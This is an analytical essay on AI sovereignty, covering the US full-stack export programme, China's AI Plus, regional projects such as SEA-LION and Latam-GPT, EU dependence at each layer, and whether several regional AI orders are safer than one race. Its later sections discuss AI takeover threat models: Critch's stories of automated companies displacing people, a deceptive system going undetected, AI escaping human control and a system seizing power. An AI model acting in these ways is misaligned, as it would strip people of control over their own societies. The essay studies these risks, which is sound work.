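The United States wants other countries to buy their whole AI stack from American companies. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of AI chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Companies assemble the packages, and the government promotes the ones it selects with loans and diplomatic help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a "full-stack" strategy. Buying a package is the quickest way for a country with few engineers to get good AI, but the American government could then interrupt the supply of every part of it.

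China's AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption at home, but it also supports open-source development and describes AI as an international public good. In July 2025, a month before the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI might become limited to a few countries and companies. Self-interest is probably also a motive. Chinese companies are short of chips and would struggle to serve the whole world from their own data centres, so they lose less than American companies would by letting others run their models.

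The free file leaves the recipient more freedom than the package does, but a country can combine the two, as many are doing.

### Five projects elsewhere

| Region | Project | What people in the region control | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission, with subsidised access to about 38,000 chips | Who gets the chips; models by Indian companies such as Sarvam | Nearly all the chips |
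| The Gulf | Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi | Land, energy and construction | Nvidia's chips, under American export licences; OpenAI and Oracle as operators |
| South-East Asia | SEA-LION, models for the region's languages, from AI Singapore | Language data, further training and testing | The underlying models, from Google, Meta or Alibaba |
| Africa | Cassava's "AI factories", starting in South Africa | Ownership and operation | Nvidia's chips |
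| Latin America | Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre | Regional data and the finished model | Meta's Llama model and Amazon's cloud |

None of these projects makes a region independent, but not all of them are meant to. An essay in Tech Policy Press distinguishes three things that governments may want: infrastructure and policy free of outside control, the capacity to carry out their own AI policy, and control over the data, computing power and capital that cross their borders. Latam-GPT does little to free infrastructure and policy from outside control, because Latin America still has no chips or large cloud companies of its own. It does help governments carry out their own AI policy, because it offers ministries a model that covers local Spanish, Portuguese and history.

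Abu Dhabi's project is almost the reverse. The United Arab Emirates will have a great deal of computing power on its territory, but American companies will operate it and American officials will decide how many chips arrive. The country will therefore rank as a major power on the first of Hawkins and colleagues' tests but remain dependent on foreign suppliers on the other two.

SEA-LION shows how a small region can gain from having several suppliers. AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION on American models and another on Alibaba's Qwen. If one company stops publishing its models or changes its licence, AI Singapore can use its data and tests with another company's model. It would have less choice about where to run the finished model, because the large American cloud companies dominate in South-East Asia too.

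Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell sovereignty as a product. A survey of their offers by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that they can give a country more control over its data, computing infrastructure and local use of models. But the study also concluded, as CIO Dive reports, that buyers will remain "structurally dependent" on the sellers for the long term. A country that buys one of these products may still be better off than before, provided it knows which kind of control it has paid for.

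### The European Union, layer by layer

The European Union is a good test of regional independence in AI because it is rich, has its own engineers and laws, and has made sovereignty an official aim. The ratings below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Layer | Rating | What the Union has | Who abroad could cut it off | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fairly strong | Electricity mostly from its own renewable and nuclear plants | Gas suppliers, above all the United States and Norway | Within weeks, mainly through prices |
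| Chips | Weak | ASML, but under 10 per cent of the world's chip production | American designers, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory makers | Over several years |
| Data centres | Middling | 27 AI cloud regions and a network of public supercomputers | American operators, in the commercial centres | Within days |
| Cloud | Weak | About 15 per cent of its own market | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or the American government | At once |
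| Models | Middling | Mistral's models, and any open model it can download | American developers of closed models | At once for closed models, slowly for open ones |
| Rules | Strong | The AI Act and a large market | Nobody, though foreign governments can apply pressure | – |

The European Union depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). That dependence won't end soon. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act to support chip design and speed up permits for factories. ASML's lithography machines give Europe bargaining power, but threatening to withhold them doesn't itself supply the chips needed to train AI models.

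The Commission also wants companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. It opened the bidding in July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money that it hopes will attract €20 billion from investors. EU funds can cover up to €500 million for each medium-sized site and €1 billion for each large one, and the participating states match them. Most of this money is for a second phase, and the EU's share of the first is only €1 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, describes roughly the same amount as committed.

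By 22 October nobody had bid to build the EU's AI gigafactories, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders often wait for the deadline. But the Commission has moved the deadline for large sites twice, from 12 November to 3 December and then, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports, to 30 December. Medium-sized sites have until February 2027. Even if all goes well, the first gigafactories are unlikely to open before 2028.

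They will also run on foreign chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so that the winners can get hardware. The public supercomputers also rely on foreign chips. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) notes that JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world. It uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The Union would decide who can use these machines and for what, which is a real gain, but it couldn't replace them without American permission.

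Europe depends most on foreign companies for cloud computing. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that three foreign companies have more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. The act would require public bodies to assess which of four levels of sovereignty each of their cloud services needs.

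| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of public-sector work | Can an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure stay in the EU | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Staff are also in the EU, and foreign governments can't get at the data or stop the service | 20% | Perhaps, if it separates off its European business |
| 3 | Europeans own and control the provider | 9% | Only with a European partner, or if the Commission makes an exception for its country |
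| 4 | Europeans also control the software, with no exceptions | 1% | No |

Under the European Commission's proposal, American companies could keep competing for up to 90 per cent of public-sector work. At the first level, which covers most of that work, a provider must keep data in Europe but can still be subject to the US CLOUD Act. The Commission also wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and the proposal doesn't restrict who may build the new centres. If American companies build most of them, Europe could triple its computing power without gaining more control over it.

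Stricter rules would be expensive. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports a think tank's estimate that the proposal could cost €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study. Up to €80 billion of the think tank's total would fall on private companies, and many of those costs would arise only if the Commission extended the rules to sectors such as banking and energy. But the study's concern about the work involved is reasonable, because a company that changes cloud provider often has to rewrite its software.

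EuroStack, a broader proposal that researchers published in 2025, would build European alternatives at every layer for about €300 billion over ten years. That is about €30 billion a year, as much as the gigafactories are supposed to raise in total. No government has agreed to fund EuroStack.

Europe has at least one serious AI model company, France's Mistral. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to install nearly 14,000 Nvidia chips near Paris, and called this part of "an independent AI stack", according to 10fconsortium, in *Sorting for Sovereignty*. The stack is independent in the sense that a French company would own the building, the model and the chips, but that company couldn't easily buy more Nvidia chips if the American government objected.

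The Union's rules are its strongest layer. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict duties for risky ones such as screening job applicants, and applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Fines reach up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Commission says that the Act doesn't cover sovereignty. The Act can require an American company to document its model, but not to keep offering it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that the United States has increased its pressure on the Union to weaken its digital rules. In July 2026 the Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, though European companies had wanted a delay too.

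Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that foreign companies can ignore rules at the worst moment if the regulator has nothing to fall back on. It recommends a small amount of shared computing power, enough to make dependence reversible, rather than building everything at home, which it says only the United States and China can afford. Reversible dependence seems the right aim for Europe. A reserve of public computers loaded with good open models, ready to run hospitals' and tax offices' most important software, would cost far less than a full European stack. It would also cover computing power and models, the two layers where a cut-off would do immediate harm.

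### Different kinds of AI, or the same kind under another flag?

These projects are nearly all the same in hardware and design. Engineers in Paris, Abu Dhabi and Johannesburg are filling data centres with Nvidia's chips to run transformers. Huang encourages this by telling governments that every country needs sovereign AI, and another essay in Tech Policy Press calls the business "sovereignty as a service". Even China's home-made chips mostly run transformers. If Hui is right that infrastructure comes with assumptions about what is worth knowing and doing, regional ownership won't remove them.

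The projects differ more in their aims. In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe didn't need to develop the most advanced technology to gain the most value from it. She wanted models tailored to European industry, using its high-quality data. This aim differs from being first to build superintelligence, and is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's benefits come through its use. China's AI Plus targets also emphasize use. But the EU announced its gigafactories as centres for frontier models, and some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence, so neither region has settled on one direction.

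The language projects aim to make existing AI useful to people whom its makers neglected. Such a model may answer questions about Javanese proverbs or Chilean law better than the American or Chinese model it was built from. It won't reason in a new way, but a farmer can still find it helpful.

The regional AI orders now being built mostly use the same kind of AI, with some real differences in language, law and use. Regional control can still matter, because it affects whether a region can change course later. A region that owns its data, runs its own copy of a model and employs people who can retrain it could decide in ten years that it wants something different from AI, without needing the supplier's agreement that a region renting all three would need.

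## Would several regional orders be safer than a race to one superintelligence?

Regional orders that all run similar AI might still be safer than a race that one country or company wins. Several powers could stop one another from doing something terrible, but they could also fight, neglect safety to keep up, or all lose control of their AI.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, weighed up a world with a single top authority, which he called a singleton. He defined it partly by its power to block any threat to its supremacy, and said it could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. So a single world order needn't be a tyranny, and even with several regional orders, a region's leading power can oppress everyone inside it.

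### What several orders protect against

When a state adopts a ruinous policy today, rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to neighbours who do better. Bostrom observes that these checks would not work against a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket". He also thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever. A world government that had permanently fixed its laws in 1750, for example, would almost certainly have kept slavery.

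Separate authorities can also learn from each other's mistakes. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. It harmed very few in the United States, because an official named Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without more evidence that it was safe. If one agency had decided for the whole world, the outcome everywhere would have depended on which official reviewed the application.

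*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of spreading power among many groups and AI systems, describes other dangers of a single AI project. The project would be an obvious target for enemies, and ruthless people would fight to control it from inside. Fewer outsiders would test its AI, so a deceptive system would be more likely to go undetected.

These benefits shrink if the orders are too alike. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that AI agents with the same weaknesses can all fail at once, and that the failure then looks like agreement. Suppose six regions have each adapted the same open model, and each asks its version whether an odd radar signal is a missile. All six could get the same wrong answer, and each would treat the other five answers as confirmation. A region would make everyone safer by training a really different model, but would add little by adapting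 another copy. This is a practical argument for Hui's technodiversity that doesn't depend on his views about the cosmos.

### What several orders make worse

In most models of AI races, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors mean more danger. *To regulate or not* (2019) explains that a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, which then wins. Gan finds that each extra company gives the others more reason to race. If every company adds its own danger, each may do somewhat less research as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

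These models describe teams and companies, and a regional order isn't necessarily a competitor. A strong European order adds no racer if Europe aims to use AI well in its factories and doesn't try to reach superintelligence first, but it does add one if Europe uses its AI gigafactories to train frontier models.

Several regional orders could also weaken each other's rules. Shipowners from rich countries have long registered their ships in Panama or Liberia, partly to avoid stricter laws at home, and an AI company could choose its region in the same way. Strict rules can also spread, since companies that want to sell in a large market sometimes apply its rules everywhere.

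War is a more serious worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two sides may disagree about which is stronger and both expect to win. One side might also enter a crisis unaware that its rival had already broken into its computers. States have sometimes started wars because they feared a rival was about to overtake them. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a place where two powers could clash.

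A balance of power isn't necessarily safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between safety and racing. When both fear disaster enough, they pause. But when each fears its rival's head start more than disaster, the only stable outcome is a race, and this happens mostly when the states are nearly equal in power. This is a problem for supporters of regional orders, who usually want the powers to be nearly equal.

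Small states might gain nothing from several regional orders. Schmitt's large spaces gave them no rights against the power that led their space, and they would be no better off with six such spaces than with two. A country next to a domineering power might well prefer a lawful world republic. Regional orders would improve its position only if it could deal with several of them, which the neighboring power may not allow.

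### Harm that nobody intends

Even peaceful and fairly careful orders could end badly. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several such stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In all of them humanity dies out, though no single person, company or machine is the cause.

In the main story, companies buy software that manages staff better than human managers do. The companies that automate fastest win business from the rest and start trading mostly with one another, until together they can mine, build and sell without people. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case against the companies. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, people depend on the companies for everything. The companies then slowly use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

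Critch retells the story with the engineers losing their jobs before the managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues regardless of who performs each step. He gives the harmless example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the wanderer hurries to rejoin them, and it makes little difference who is in front.

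Competition between regions could drive such a process. In one scenario, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either do the same or lose influence. In another, three rapidly growing machine organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth into three sectors, which creates a balance between large spaces but does not help the people who live in them.

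Critch also describes two countries that deter each other with automatic detection systems. One system malfunctions and reports an attack, and the retaliation kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and no information except the machine's report.

Other researchers replied that the company stories rely on ordinary misalignment. An AI that really ran a company for its shareholders would warn them that the oxygen was running out and spend the company's money on keeping them alive. Critch answered that the directors would already have told the AI to act faster than they could follow, because rival boards had done the same. Every board would prefer a slower pace, but the boards would have failed to agree on one.

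The critics seem right about the ending of Critch's scenario, because it is hard to see how every shareholder could suffocate unless the machines had stopped doing what their owners wanted. But his point about competition holds even if the harm falls far short of extinction. Machines that each do what their owners want can still cause harm together, just as a fishing fleet can empty the sea when every boat does what its owner wants.

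*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops the same worry, arguing that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through small advances in AI, without a sudden leap or a hostile machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. The objection is fair, since a war or a chip shortage could stop progress for years. A deliberate pause is less likely among rivals, though, because each would suspect the others of continuing. Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent this kind of harmful evolution by changing what competition rewards, but several orders could do so only by agreement.

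### Fifteen agreements instead of one

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that several powers accept a common limit on AI, and that each pair signs an agreement to inspect each other. With n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers need one agreement and six need fifteen. Suppose also that each power has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one exceeds it that year is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

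| | Two powers | Six powers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements between pairs | 1 | 15 |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 10% | 26% |
| Chance of at least one breach in ten years | 64% | 95% |
| Chance in a year of a breach that nobody spots, if each other power has a 30% chance of spotting it | 7% | 5% |

In the first three rows, two powers do better than six. For six to do as well, each would have to cut its chance of cheating to about 1.7 per cent a year. Over ten years, even two fairly trustworthy powers will probably have a breach, so an agreement has to be able to survive one.

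Six powers do better in the last row, because each would have five others watching it instead of one. If each watcher had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a breach, five together would catch 83 per cent of breaches. They would catch fewer if they shared their intelligence or used the same AI to analyse satellite pictures, because they would tend to miss the same things.

The calculation also leaves out how much damage a breach would do. A single power would look safest in the first three rows, because it would need no agreements and have only a 5 per cent chance of breaking its own rule. But nobody could inspect that power, punish it or take over if it collapsed. If one of six roughly equal powers committed a breach, the other five might contain damage that could be irreversible under a single unchecked power.

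The breaches are also unlikely to be independent. A power that catches a rival cheating may start cheating too, so breaches would come in clusters. If each power's yearly chance of a breach stays at 5 per cent, clustering means fewer years with any breach but more years in which the whole agreement collapses.

The need for fifteen agreements is the easiest problem to solve, because six powers that all admit inspectors from one common agency need only six. Most countries already handle nuclear material this way, through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

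### How long a balance could last

Whether several regional orders are safer depends a good deal on whether the singularity hypothesis is true. If AI improves steadily and rivals copy each advance within months, several orders could stay roughly level for decades. A region that made a mistake would usually have time to notice it, and the others would have time to avoid repeating it.

An intelligence explosion in one region could end the balance between regions within months. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, that region could pull ahead through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, but advanced AI might make growth speed up as an economy gets larger. In an extreme case, a country's growth rate would be proportional to its size. If the leader started 10 per cent larger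 than its rival, then by the time the rival had grown tenfold, the leader would have grown a hundredfold and be eleven times the rival's size.

Forethought, a research group, concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. Its analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country. They might well do so, and a balance of power could therefore be most dangerous as it ends.

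Other regions would still have some influence if the explosion were confined to software. The leader would need new chips to take full advantage of its software, and the machines that make the best ones come from the Netherlands. If the software soon reached the limit of what existing chips can run, the slower work of building factories and power stations could give the others years to catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) therefore lists outcomes ranging from one where competitors soon catch up with the first developer of human-level AI and not much changes, to one where that developer becomes in effect the government of the world.

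Several regions might have intelligence explosions at about the same time. The balance between regions could then survive while the people in each region lost control, as in Critch's stories. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that even one advanced system that would gain by seizing power could destabilise all the others.

Several regional orders are probably safer than one if progress is slow, because their mistakes are smaller and easier to correct. If progress is explosive, having several orders gives little protection by itself and may create more places where an explosion can start. Regional orders are a good way to live with AI that people can control, but keeping it under control requires other measures.

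### Regional freedom with a few common limits

There are options between one order and several. Bostrom's singleton could contain many kinds of societies and enforce only a few background rules. It wouldn't need a government, because if enough states followed a common code and favored others that did, the rest would have a reason to join.

Regions could limit their common rules to dangers that cross borders. Thalidomide harmed people where companies sold it, so each country could safely make its own decision about the drug. An engineered virus or an AI system that had escaped human control wouldn't stop at a border. The common rules could therefore cover help with biological weapons, automatic decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and very large projects in which AI designs its successors without people. Regions could decide for themselves about privacy, schools, medicine, and what a chatbot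 may say about religion.

Arms control offers some precedents for this division. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, both ran nuclear programmes that worried their neighbours. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects both countries. Each kept its nuclear industry but gave up all nuclear explosives.

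The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. AI is more like biology than nuclear power in this respect, because a small group can do dangerous work in an ordinary-looking building. Very large AI projects are easier to find because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity.

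Limits also go out of date. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to restrict their battleships. They soon began competing in cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less, and Japan left at the end of 1936. A limit on chips could fail in a similar way if better software made each chip more useful. Inspectors would have to lower the limit regularly, and the powers gaining most from better software would have the strongest reason to object.

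Most current proposals for sharing control of advanced AI are less regional than this. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill tentatively prefers a joint project by democracies, including the United States, to a US government project, regulated private companies or a UN-led project. One model is Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with a majority. MacAskill worries that his project would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power. China would probably be outside it, so the world would still have at least two competing orders and need a common limit.

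A larger coalition project is also not obviously safer than several smaller ones. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging Western efforts would probably do more harm than good because it would put too much power in one place, though it describes this conclusion as very uncertain.

A limit that binds both the United States and China is harder to arrange. Sullivan and Feldman think such a pact would be fragile, because the two countries distrust each other and either could gain a lot by breaking it. They think it would be more achievable if advanced AI turns out to be easy to copy, because both governments would then fear its use by terrorists and rogue states. This is encouraging for regional orders, which also do best when nobody can keep a lead for long.

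AI might make such agreements easier to keep. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes programs that can read each other's code to check in advance how the other will respond. Two governments could use programs like these to carry out parts of a treaty, such as releasing inspection data only when the other side releases its own. Each government would still have to check that the other was running the code it had shown.

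Someone also has to act when a power breaks the rules. If six powers are roughly equal, the other five can badly hurt the offender by cutting off its chips and trade, but a power that has already pulled far ahead can ignore them. A common limit on runaway AI research would therefore have to be in force before anyone was close to getting that far ahead, when many governments would still doubt that they needed it.
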